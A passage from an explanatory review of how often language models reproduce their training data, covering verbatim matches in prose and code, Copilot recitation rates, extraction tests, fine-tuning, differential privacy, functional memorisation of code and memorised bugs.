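| GPT-4 Turbo | Tutorial on computer vision | 660 | Code |
| GPT-4o | Tutorial on the transformer architecture | 605 | Code |
| GPT-4o mini | Tutorial on computer vision | 513 | Code |
| o1-mini | Encyclopedia article on black holes | 413 | Prose |
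| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | News article on gravitational waves | 401 | Prose |
| o1-preview | Tutorial on setting up an Nginx server | 305 | Terminal output |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Tutorial on a chat application | 237 | Code |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Tutorial on computer vision | 219 | Code |

Eight of the thirteen models have code or a configuration file as their longest match. The two Llama models reproduced the same 699 characters.

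The 305-character match from o1-preview, an OpenAI model, does not look like copying when read, because it is a status message that a firewall prints. Tutorials on installing Nginx, a program that serves web pages, usually explain how to let web traffic through the computer's firewall, and the reader then types a command to check the result. The message has a line confirming that the firewall is active, three column headings, and four rows listing Nginx and the remote-login program OpenSSH as allowed from anywhere. More than half of the characters are spaces and line breaks that align the columns.

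Anyone who configured the firewall this way and pasted the result into a tutorial would produce the same text. An author could instead write "the firewall now accepts web traffic and remote logins", but readers want the exact output to compare with their own screens. The tutorial's author chose which rules to set and whether to show the output, and the firewall determined nearly everything else. Copyright can protect very little of this text, and there is no way to tell which of many tutorials the model learned from.

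The model had no firewall to run, so it must still have memorised the headings and column widths from pages that show them. A match can therefore be good evidence of memorisation even when it is poor evidence that the model copied anyone's expression.

Claude 3 Haiku's match for the same request is harder to judge. It contains most of the standard configuration file that Ubuntu, a version of Linux, installs with Nginx, including a comment on why an old security protocol is missing. Exact settings are useful, but a tutorial could have shown only the lines the reader needs to change.

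In an article about black holes, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters word for word from a Wikipedia passage on the history of the idea, from the 18th century to the discovery of neutron stars. OpenAI's o1-mini reproduced part of the same passage. A writer could present those facts in many ways, so chance cannot explain such a long match. Wikipedia, like Stack Overflow, uses a CC BY-SA licence, so this match is closer than any of the code examples to what a Stack Overflow contributor might object to.

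Language models can put text in quotation marks and still credit the wrong source. In an article about the founding of OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced a sentence from the company's announcement and attributed it to Elon Musk.

### Asking for original text

The researchers also tested whether an instruction could prevent the overlap on 11 of the 15 tasks. They told the models to write text that was "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet". The average overlap rate fell from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. A typical general chatbot prompt, which did not mention originality, had a smaller effect.

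The instruction shortened the longest matches, but models still occasionally reproduced 600 to 700 characters. One likely reason is that the instruction conflicts with some requests, such as those for tutorials, where completely original commands would not work.

### Measurements on newer models

Searching a model's training data directly avoids the undercount. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech did this for three open models, including OLMo 3 32B, released in late 2025, in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). They gave the models sentences that do not occur in the training data, then searched all of that data for each continuation, counting matches of at least 50 tokens (roughly 150 to 200 characters).

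Everyday sentences led to a long match in 0.4% to 0.9% of individual outputs, and sentences on subjects close to the training data did so in 1.4% to 2.8%. When the researchers drew ten outputs for each sentence in the second group, 10.7% to 16.2% of those sentences produced at least one long match.

The experiment also casts doubt on short matches. The researchers' own prompts shared runs of up to 49 tokens with the training data, even though the data did not contain them as whole sentences. A 50-character match is well within that range. But Barmina and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained, which continue a text instead of answering a request, and they warn against applying the results to chatbots.

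The evidence on prose is narrower for current commercial models. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, the titles and abstracts of existing papers and asked them to write the papers. The generated papers did not reproduce the originals, some of which were probably in the training data. The researchers compared each generated paper only with its original and one unrelated paper, so they could not detect text from elsewhere on the web.

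Some current models reproduce a great deal of code. In *E2E-SWE*, where models write whole programs from a specification, Claude Fable 5 wrote one program in which 98% of the 12-token runs also occurred in the original project. The model had no network access, so it could not have downloaded the original project. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 copied code nearly verbatim, though in a test that supplied the start of each passage.

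### GitHub's 2021 count of copied suggestions

GitHub Copilot is an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (2021), GitHub counted how often an early version repeated its training data while nearly 300 employees used it in their daily work. Unlike Aerni and colleagues, GitHub checked the output, 453,780 suggestions of Python code, against the model's actual training code.

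A suggestion had to share at least 60 "words" with that code, in the same order. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, and an average line had ten words, so the threshold was about six lines. Code the user had already typed counted towards the 60 if the match extended into it.

The filter flagged 473 suggestions, about 0.1% of the total. Removing near-duplicates left 185. A GitHub engineer read these and set aside 144 that were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or common code with few other ways to write it. The firewall output would probably have been set aside as common code. GitHub called the remaining 41 recitations. They amounted to about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a programmer used Copilot.

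Most recitations came near the beginning of a file, where Copilot had little context. It once began an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training. Barmina and colleagues found the same tendency in 2026. When OLMo 3 was given no prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained a long match, and most of the longest matches were code or coding exercises.

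*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that ChatGPT's code became more similar to existing code when the prompt included context from the original project. This is compatible with the finding that more context can reduce copying, because context from the original project leads the model to reproduce memorised text, while context from a programmer's own new project makes this less likely.

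Reported rates for code vary widely, largely because researchers define a match differently. In the 2025 ChatGPT experiment, at most 3.35% of cases were close to code under licences that require adaptations to stay open. *An Empirical Study of Code Clones from Commercial AI Code Generators* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of up to 7.50%, but its count includes copies with renamed variables. GitHub's documentation puts the rate for Copilot below 1%, based on comparing about 150 characters.

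### From a low rate to many copies

A rate of one in 11,000 sounds negligible, but each programmer in GitHub's trial received about 1,150 suggestions a week. By 2023, according to GitHub (2023), more than a million developers had used Copilot. As an illustration, suppose that a million people used it every week and received recitations at the 2021 rate of 41 in 396 weeks of use:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{41}{396} \approx 104{,}000 \text{ recitations a week}$$

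This is not an estimate of what happened, because GitHub changed Copilot after the trial to stop it making suggestions in nearly empty files, which would have removed some recitations. Programmers also reject many suggestions, and the trial did not count how many recitations they kept.

The copies would not be spread evenly among authors. All 41 recitations matched code in at least ten files, and 35 matched code in more than a hundred, so most copies would repeat a small number of very popular passages. The sample is too small to show that an answer nobody had pasted elsewhere would be safe from copying. If 7% of recitations came from code in fewer than ten files, a sample of 41 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. In the illustration, 7% would be around 7,000 copies a week.

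## Extracting training data from code models

GitHub and Aerni et al. counted copies that appeared while people used models normally. In an extraction test, researchers give a model the start of a training example and check whether it produces the rest. In the best-known test, a code model completed 47% of the examples, whereas Copilot recited training code in about one in 11,000 suggestions. Much of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the examples and the prompts.

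### How the test works

The researcher takes a passage from the training data, say 100 tokens of a Python file, and splits it into a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix of 50. The model receives only the prefix and generates 50 tokens. If they match the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted. Repeating this for a thousand passages gives an extraction rate. Some researchers also report similarity scores such as BLEU.

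In most of these tests the model always takes the most likely next token, a procedure called greedy decoding, so each passage simply passes or fails. To allow for random drawing and repeated attempts, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, measured how likely the suffix is. For a suffix of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the probability of generating all of it in one attempt is

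$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{k} \Pr(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

A single pass of the model over the passage gives every factor, so the researcher doesn't have to generate anything. Each attempt fails with probability $1 - p$, and $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing the suffix at least once is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If the model gives each of the suffix's 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, then $p = 0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. About one attempt in 200 succeeds, and the probability of producing the suffix at least once in 100 attempts is about 0.40. Greedy decoding would produce it every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most likely one.

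Greedy decoding can also miss a suffix that random sampling can find. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B, a 2023 model, ranked the correct token first at the first 36 positions but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. Random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens produced the whole suffix in 16.2% of attempts.

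An overall extraction rate measured with greedy decoding can be too low for someone who asks thousands of times and too high for someone who asks once. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection that is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages. Random sampling could extract 9.04% with unlimited attempts, but it took about 17 attempts per passage before 1.3% of them had at least an even chance of appearing.

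Requiring an exact match causes another undercount, because a single changed token counts as a failure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, a 2023 model, produced the exact suffix with probability 0.1431, or about one time in seven. Also counting just two near-identical versions raised the probability to 0.3579.

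A 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens changed, too many to check. The researchers followed the most probable continuations and added up the probabilities of those close to the original, which gives a minimum for the chance of extraction. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, counting these near-identical versions raised the share of passages with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of extraction from 1.42% to 2.57%. In code, this approach can catch a renamed variable but would miss a thorough rewrite that behaves the same way. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) examines such rewrites.

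### Separating memorisation from prediction

Because a model can also complete a predictable passage that it has never seen, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare each passage with controls, which are passages of the same kind and length that the model cannot have trained on. Wikipedia articles written after the training cutoff can serve as controls for older ones. If $N$ is the number of controls, each passage gets the value

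$$\frac{1 + \text{number of controls with at least as high a probability}}{N + 1}$$

If a model assigns a passage a higher probability than all 99 controls, the passage gets a p-value of 0.01. An unseen passage of the same kind would rank first at most 1% of the time, so memorisation is the better explanation.

Testing with short suffixes overstates how much training data can be extracted. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but it also completed 1.84% of those from newer articles, which were not in that data. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

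With longer suffixes, a model may have memorised a passage but be so unlikely to produce it that no user would ever see it. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on 50-token suffixes from books, a probability as low as $10^{-27}$ could be enough to indicate memorisation. They therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

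Hayes and colleagues had made a looser comparison, using unseen emails from another collection. For 4.4% of the Enron passages, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing the passage within 500,000 attempts. The figure for the unseen passages was 0.3%. Prediction without memorisation therefore explains few of the 50-token matches in email. It may explain more of the matches in code, because so much code follows fixed patterns, and older tests of code models mostly didn't include a comparison with unseen text.

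### Where the 47% comes from

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen did not know exactly which files were in the training data of many of the models they studied in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2024, first posted in 2023). So they collected Python files with at least five copies on GitHub, which were likely to be in the training data, and took random passages of 150 tokens. They gave the first 100 tokens of each passage to CodeGen-2B-Mono, a 2022 model from Salesforce, and kept the passage only if the model completed the last 50. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining passages.

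In the test, each model received only the 50 tokens just before the suffix. CodeGen-16B-Mono, the largest model in the same family, completed 47.1% of the 1,000 passages. This is not the share of its training data that it can reproduce, because every passage came from a file with several copies and a smaller version of the model had already completed it from a longer prefix. If 1% of the passages tried had passed that selection, the 47% would amount to about 0.5% of those tried, all from duplicated files.

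The researchers chose the 1,000 passages because CodeGen-2B-Mono had completed each one from a 100-token prefix. With 50-token prefixes, it completed only 30.3% of them.

| Exact matches by model size | Trained on several programming languages | Then trained further on Python |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 2 billion | 20.4% | 30.3% |
| 6 billion | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| 16 billion | 29.7% | 47.1% |

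The rate rises with model size and, except in the smallest model, with further training on Python. A 2-billion-parameter version trained only on the Pile's mix of general text and code reached 7.7%. These versions can almost serve as reference models for one another, but the further training also made the later ones better at predicting Python in general. The passages were also selected using a Python version, which favoured the later models.

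The type of content helps to separate the two explanations. A model can often predict the next line of a loop from the code before it, but it can usually reproduce the next entry in a table of constants only if it has memorised it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues classed 135 of the passages as mainly data, such as Python dictionaries, and 679 as program logic. By their counts, the 16-billion-parameter Python model completed 69% of the data passages and 44% of the logic. The 350-million-parameter version completed 38% and 6%, so most of the little it reproduced was probably memorised.

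The researchers also concluded that code models memorise less than text models do. That comparison is shaky because a different model selected the text passages and the text set excluded prefixes with more than one possible continuation.

### Outputs without a prefix

Without a prefix, a researcher can't choose which passage to extract, but can see what the model generates most readily. In *What Do Code Models Memorize?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested CodeParrot this way. CodeParrot is a small Python model that Hugging Face released in 2021. They gave it only the start-of-text token, generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens, and searched the training data for runs of at least six lines that matched the outputs exactly.

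They found 40,125 different memorised snippets, the longest of which was 53 lines. About 57% of the outputs contained at least one, and there are more snippets than outputs because one output can contain several. Early Copilot also recited training code most often in nearly empty files, so the 57% rate probably overstates what a programmer would see in the middle of a project.

In a random sample of 381 snippets that the model repeated, 277 contained documentation and 239 contained code logic; some contained both. Licence and copyright notices were the most common content, appearing in 216 snippets, followed by import statements in 129. Only 39 contained a method definition. The full set of outputs also included 914 email addresses and 25 keys, such as passwords for online services, that matched the training data.

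The mix of snippets changed when Yang and colleagues prompted the model with function headers from files outside its training data, which is closer to how programmers use an assistant. In another sample of 381 snippets, 304 contained code logic, and the number with method calls rose from 25 to 60.

They also looked at StarCoder, a larger model from 2023, and found that 75 of 100 outputs contained code that exists on GitHub. As with the 47%, selection explains much of the figure, because these were the 100 outputs that ranked highest on a score designed to pick out memorised text.

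### After fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune code models on their own files, so the extraction rate for the original model may not hold for the version people use. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested this in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* with StarCoder2, an open model family from 2024, on 1,000 Java passages that had more than three copies in the pretraining data. They describe no filter for passages a model had already completed, so their rates are closer to a true rate for frequently copied Java than the 47% is for Python.

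StarCoder2-15B completed 54.9% of the passages from prefixes of 250 tokens. After fine-tuning on 20,000 other Java files, it completed 23.5%. With 100-token prefixes, the completion rate fell most for licences, from 76% to 12%, while the rate for data fell from 81% to 29%.

The model may still retain the text despite the drop. Its average BLEU score with 250-token prefixes fell much less, from 0.79 to 0.62, so many of the new failures may be near misses. The researchers also used only greedy decoding, which can miss a suffix that is still quite likely under the model.

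The experiment also provides the baseline that the 2023 test lacked. The fine-tuning files contained no near-copies of StarCoder2's pretraining files, and Salerno and colleagues tested passages from them both before and after fine-tuning. These are the results for the 15-billion-parameter model with 100-token prefixes:

| Copies of the passage in the fine-tuning files | Completed before fine-tuning | Completed after fine-tuning |
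|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% |

For the most frequently copied passages, the model had reached half of its final completion rate before it trained on the files. Most of these early completions were probably licences. Of the 120 passages that the smallest model completed before this training, 107 were licence text, which it must have learned from other files. An extraction test can therefore detect real memorisation but lead researchers to attribute it to the wrong files.

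The first row matters most to someone whose answer nobody has pasted elsewhere. Fine-tuning raised the rate for such passages by about five percentage points. But fine-tuning made three passes through this small set of files, whereas in pretraining a unique passage may appear only once or twice among trillions of tokens.

### Changing the prompt

A prefix copied exactly from the training data is an unusually strong reminder, and few users would type one by chance. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, measured how far a code model's success depends on exact wording. They define a model's *memorisation advantage* on a task $x$ with correct answer $y$ as

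$$|\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\,|$$

where $x'$ is a similar task that the model has not seen. In practice, they made five increasingly altered versions of each task, either by rephrasing the instructions or by giving variables random names. The score is the largest drop in performance from one version to the next. If performance slides from 0.9 to 0.4 in five equal steps, the score is 0.1. If it makes the same fall in one step, the score is 0.5, and the researchers treat such a sudden fall as a sign of memorisation.

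Researchers tested eight open models on 19 sets of tasks. A StarCoder model scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while most scores for code generation were below 0.4. On CVEFixes, a public collection of security fixes that many researchers suspected was in the training data, every model scored below 0.1.

Djiré and colleagues note that a high score can also mean that a model does not understand the task well enough to cope with the change. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model that has seen a text very many times may tolerate small changes to it. The measure therefore cannot correct the 47% in either direction. Researchers could usefully extend the extraction test in the same way, by renaming the variables in the prefix and checking whether the model still produces the suffix. If it usually failed, rates from exact prefixes would be a poor guide to what happens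 when a programmer writes new code.

Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, 2026) kept the prefixes exact but put other documents in front of them, as a chatbot with a search tool might. They tested three open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on 50,000 random passages of web text. They counted a 32-token suffix as extractable if its probability was above $e^{-16}$, or about one in nine million. At that probability, an even chance of seeing the suffix takes about six million attempts.

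Even by this generous standard, fewer than 2% of the passages were extractable from any of the models. The passages were web text instead of code, so this is not a corrected version of the 47%, but it gives an idea of how low rates can be when nobody selects the passages in advance.

The added documents came from Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and a medical archive. Most extractable passages stayed extractable whether the document was closely related to the prefix, unrelated or absent. The passages that changed were mainly near the threshold, and more of them stopped being extractable than became extractable. The added documents made less difference when the prefix was longer.

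Chat formatting had a clearer effect. When Satvaty and colleagues placed the prefix inside a user's message, measured memorisation fell substantially for all three models, because a chat model then writes a reply instead of continuing the text. The older rates for code come from models that continued a bare prefix, so they are probably higher than what a chatbot's users would see.

### Training with added noise

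Developers can also try to limit memorisation during training. *Differential privacy* restricts how much any single example can affect the finished model. Take two sets of training data, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one example. For every set $S$ of possible results, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less a single example can affect the trained model. To limit that effect, the training software calculates how each example would change the model's parameters, scales down any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the average change.

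Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six code models on Python files from 25 GitHub projects, with and without this noise. They then tested extraction on 3,000 passages, with five outputs for each, and counted both exact and near-verbatim matches. They left out passages that a model could already complete before fine-tuning, which avoids the problem with licences in the StarCoder2 experiment.

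At $\varepsilon = 10$, the weakest setting tested, memorisation of licences fell by about 70%, that of import statements by almost 100%, and that of control flow (loops and conditions) by only about 20%. Stronger settings reduced memorisation only slightly more. The evidence for these reductions comes from the experiment rather than the formal guarantee, which is very loose at $\varepsilon = 10$ because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. The figure for licences is also based on only about 21 passages, 0.7% of the 3,000.

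Adding noise appeared to have only small drawbacks. The models trained with noise were slightly worse at predicting other files from the same projects but passed about as many programming tests as before, and Catal and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in training time or energy use. With six models, however, their test for comparing pairs of settings can detect a significant difference only if all six change in the same direction, so they could easily have missed a modest loss of skill. The noise may also have kept the models from learning much from the 25 projects, which would reduce memorisation without affecting the skills from pretraining.

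Adding noise during fine-tuning does not protect passages that a model memorised in pretraining, when it sees most public question-and-answer posts. The differential privacy guarantee also covers each training example separately. If programmers have pasted the same Stack Overflow answer into twenty files, the training data contains twenty examples of it, and the $\varepsilon$ for the answer as a whole is twenty times as large.

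## When a model repeats the logic of code but not its text

Extraction tests compare text, so they miss a program that a model has memorised but written out differently. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, published in June 2026, researchers at Meta and Imperial College London use the term *functional memorisation* for reproducing the behaviour of a training example's code in different text. To look for it, they ran functions from the training data and a model's versions of them on the same inputs and compared how the two behaved.

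### Four types of clone

Researchers who study duplicated code call two similar pieces of code *clones* and sort them into four types. Here is a function that returns the price of posting a parcel, followed by a clone of each type:

```python
# Original
def price(kg):
    if kg <= 2:
        return 5
    return 9

# Type I: only spacing and comments differ
def price(kg):
    if kg <= 2: return 5   # small parcel
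    return 9

# Type II: names differ as well
def cost(weight):
    if weight <= 2:
        return 5
    return 9

# Type III: some statements differ
def cost(weight):
    result = 9
    if weight <= 2:
        result = 5
    return result

# Type IV: same behaviour, different code
def cost(weight):
    return 5 + 4 * (weight > 2)
```

The last version works because Python treats "true" as 1 and "false" as 0 in arithmetic. All five functions return 5 for parcels up to 2 kg and 9 for heavier ones. A search for matching text easily finds the Type I clone but finds little to match in the Type IV clone. Running the code would show that the functions behave the same way, but matching behaviour alone is weak evidence of memorisation, as is matching text alone.

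### The three conditions

The researchers compared a *target* model, which had trained on a function, with a reference model that had not. If $x$ is the training function, $x_T$ the target model's version and $x_R$ the reference model's version, the function counts as functionally memorised when

- $\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x_T) \ge 0.8$, so the target model's version behaves like the original;
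- $\text{BLEU}(x, x_T) < 0.75$, so its text is not a near-verbatim copy;
- $\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x_R) < 0.8$, so the reference model's version behaves differently.

The third condition is a test of *counterfactual memorisation*. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the change in a model's predictions when developers leave one document out of its training. The aim was to filter out familiar phrases, public knowledge and templates, which other measures count as memorised because they occur so often. Leaving out one copy of a common software licence or a popular forum answer would change almost nothing, so a researcher testing the answer would have to leave out every copy.

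Retraining a large model for each function would cost far too much, so the researchers used earlier versions of the same models as references. For OLMo 3, the reference was the model at the end of pretraining, and the target was the model after mid-training, when the functions were included in the training data. They made similar comparisons for two 2023 models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to filter random functions of 10 to 50 lines for logic that an owner would want to keep confidential, such as pricing rules. They instructed it to reject textbook algorithms, tutorials and exercises. About 7–10% of functions passed, and the researchers kept up to 5,000 from each dataset.

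### Running both versions

Each model received the function's signature, which gives its name and inputs, and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. The prompt left out the original's description of what the function does. The researchers then ran the original and the model's version on $N$ inputs and calculated

$$\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x^*) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{Exec}(x, I_k) = \text{Exec}(x^*, I_k)\right]$$

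Here $x^*$ is the model's version, and $I_k$ is everything the function reads in one run, including files and settings. Exec is everything an observer could see the function do, such as returning a value, raising an error, writing a file or contacting another service. The bracket is 1 only if all of this matches.

Most real functions cannot run on their own. For example, a function that saves a customer's order needs a database, a customer and an order. The researchers gave each function to a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, which built stand-ins for whatever was missing. The agent designed ten inputs from the original function alone, so the inputs would not favour either model. It then ran all three versions, each with a fresh set of stand-ins.

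A result counted only if at least eight inputs ran on the original, covered at least 80% of its lines and produced at least two different outcomes. About 90% of functions met this standard, but only 80% of Rust functions did. The agent succeeded on 90.2% of one set of Python functions. When the researchers instead prompted the same Claude model for inputs and set-up code, with one chance to correct errors, it succeeded on 12.8%.

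The agent took between two and five minutes per function on average. Scores also varied somewhat between agents. The two that agreed most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had scores with a correlation of 0.79. A function near the threshold could therefore count as memorised with one agent but not another.

### The sales commission example

In one example, OLMo 3 32B had to complete a function given only its name, `calculate_commission_rate`, and its inputs, a city and a sales volume.

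| | Training function | Model after mid-training | Model before mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Sofia, Varna, Plovdiv | Sofia, Varna, Plovdiv | New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Houston |
| Rates for Varna | 4.5%, 7.5%, 10%, 13% | 4.5%, 7.5%, 10%, 13% | None |
| Rate changes at sales of | 500, 1,000 and 10,000 | 500, 1,000 and 10,000 | No change |
| Unknown city | Raises an error | Returns 0 | Returns 0 |
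| BLEU | – | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Functional similarity | – | 0.8 | 0.0 |

For sales of 800 in Varna, the training function goes through a list of limits and rates until it reaches the limit of 1,000, which is above 800, and returns 7.5%. The later model's version stores the rates without the limits and uses a chain of conditions to select the second rate, also 7.5%. The two versions handle errors differently, so if the agent had tested more invalid cities and negative sales, the score could have fallen below 0.8 and the function would not have counted.

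A model could not derive these cities and rates from general programming skill, so it must have memorised them. They match an exercise from a beginners' course at SoftUni, a Bulgarian programming school, and the researchers found at least three other functions in the training data with very similar logic. The cities and rates are therefore probably not a company's secret. Another of the researchers' examples, a function that issues speeding tickets but allows drivers an extra 5 on their birthday, matches an exercise on the practice site CodingBat. The selection evidently let some exercises through, and the logic of an exercise does not belong to the students who solved it.

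### How common functional memorisation was

Depending on the dataset, OLMo 3 32B had functionally memorised between 1.0% and 3.4% of the selected functions. The 7B version had memorised 0.7% to 2.8%, and the larger model's rates were 20–70% higher on the same data. StarCoder and CrystalCoder had rates of 0.3–0.5%, perhaps because they produce less working code. Near-verbatim memorisation, measured with the same kind of reference check, affected 0.3–1.0% of functions across the models. These rates do not apply to the 90% or more of functions that failed the selection.

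Text matching missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged, partly because it used BLEU, a text-similarity score that can be low even when a reader would see a copy. For example, StarCoder's completion of a function that turns a password into an encryption key had what the researchers call marginal differences from the original. One unbroken run of shared text covered about half of the function, yet the completion's BLEU score was only 0.23, so it counted as functional memorisation.

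Comparing functions by running them also misses copies. Of the functions that text matching flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original. For example, OLMo 3 32B reproduced, with a BLEU score of 0.88, a function that looks up book ratings on Goodreads, but replaced the original's access key with a variable. This changed the request that the function sends, so its functional similarity was zero, although the programmer who wrote the original would probably still call it a copy.

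#### How much was due to chance

The results for C suggest that some of the counted cases are not memorisation. OLMo 3 32B reproduced the behaviour of 8.1% of the C functions after mid-training and up to 6.3% before it, and 3.4% counted as memorised. The two versions can therefore have had at most 8.1 − 3.4 = 4.7% in common, which leaves at least

$$6.3\% - 4.7\% = 1.6\%$$

that the model reproduced only *before* mid-training. Training on those functions cannot explain why the earlier version did better. Further training changes many of a model's outputs, and with one output per function, some will switch from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. If chance produced equally many switches in both directions, it would account for almost half of the 3.4%. The net gain of 1.8 percentage points is a more cautious estimate, although it would be too low if the model forgot some functions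 while memorising others.

Sampling several outputs per function would help to separate memorisation from chance. The researchers did something similar when they tried to train the memorised functions out of the model. They sampled alternative versions of 275 memorised Python functions, including 65 near-verbatim cases. For 80 of the 275, they found no suitable alternative because the model kept reproducing the memorised version even with a high level of randomness, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for those functions.

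The reference models are imperfect in other ways. Mid-training included much more than the selected functions and may have made the model better at programming in general, which would inflate the rates. On the other hand, some of the functions had already appeared in pretraining, and the third condition would exclude any that the reference model memorised then.

### Many versions of the same logic

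The researchers suspected that functional memorisation comes from seeing many rewritten versions of the same code. They searched OLMo 3's mid-training data for *semantic duplicates*, which have similar meanings according to their embeddings but share little text. Python functions that the model reproduced in behaviour but not in text had an average of 83 semantic duplicates, compared with 14 for functions it reproduced in neither way. Near-copies of the text better predicted which functions the model reproduced near-verbatim. Both patterns held in all five programming languages.

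However, this comparison did not use the reference model. Common programming tasks have many semantic duplicates, but they are also easy to solve without memorising those duplicates, so part of the difference may not be due to memorisation.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that semantic duplicates are common in OLMo 3's training data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one. For example, the reference solution to one exercise flattens a nested list with a stack of unfinished items, while its duplicate uses a function that calls itself. Together, the standard filters that the researchers tried removed only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

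Training on rewritten versions also seems to affect a model differently from training on exact copies. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on exact copies of half of the MBPP exercises, its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on that half and 9 on the other. When they used rewritten versions instead, its accuracy rose by only 2 points on the half whose rewrites it had seen and by 7 on the other. The rewrites apparently made the model better at this kind of exercise without helping it much with the particular exercises it had seen. If a model has trained on many variants of a program and writes code that behaves the same way, it may therefore be using a general skill. Arbitrary details that reappear in its code, such as the commission rates, are better evidence of memorisation.

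### Testing paraphrased forum answers

All the functions came from code repositories or rewritten versions of such code, and a test of Stack Overflow answers would need a different prompt. A function signature reveals little about what the function does, but a forum question usually describes what the code has to do. If the question were how to remove duplicates from a list, both the target and the reference model would produce correct code, so the third condition would exclude the answer. The test would be informative mainly for answers with details that do not follow from the question, such as an obscure setting or a workaround for one version of a library.

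Much of the code in answers is also incomplete. An agent could build a small program around a one-line fragment, but the result would depend partly on the agent's own code.

Explanations cannot be run like code, so a researcher would need another way to compare them. They could list an answer's distinctive points, such as its choice of example, a warning and a recommended setting, and calculate the share that recur in the model's reply. People or language models would have to judge whether each point recurs. Even a small error rate would matter, because memorised answers are likely to be rare.

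The Meta and Imperial researchers tested whether a language model could replace the execution test by reading two functions and judging whether they were equivalent. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 68% of the true matches while wrongly flagging 1% of the other functions. BLEU found only 29% at the same false-alarm rate. Of the 4,510 Python functions in this test, 89 were true matches. Claude would therefore find about 61 of them and wrongly flag 44 others, so about two in five of its flags would be wrong.

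Finding a reference model that was not trained on the same answers would be even harder. OLMo 2's mid-training data included Stack Exchange posts, so a researcher could compare the model before and after that stage. But the earlier version may already have been trained on copies of those answers from other websites. A cleaner experiment would train two smaller models and remove the chosen threads from one model's training data, along with copies on other websites and other threads that give the same answer.

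### Repeating faulty code

A model that memorises code can also memorise the bugs in it. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a buggy version of a line makes a model prefer it to the corrected one. They used 16,899 bugs from public Java projects, each fixed by changing a single statement, and checked which versions appeared in The Stack v2, a collection of public code the models had trained on.

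The table shows how often StarCoder2-7B, a 2024 model, gave the fix a higher score on each of two measures. One is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives a version's tokens. The other uses only the probability of the version's least likely token.

| Version in the training data | Pairs | Average commits before the fix | Fix preferred, by geometric mean | Fix preferred, by least likely token |
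|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 | 4,735 | 57% | 76% |
| Both | 2,169 | 9,328 | 51% | 73% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 6,373 | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 14,152 | 44% | 78% |

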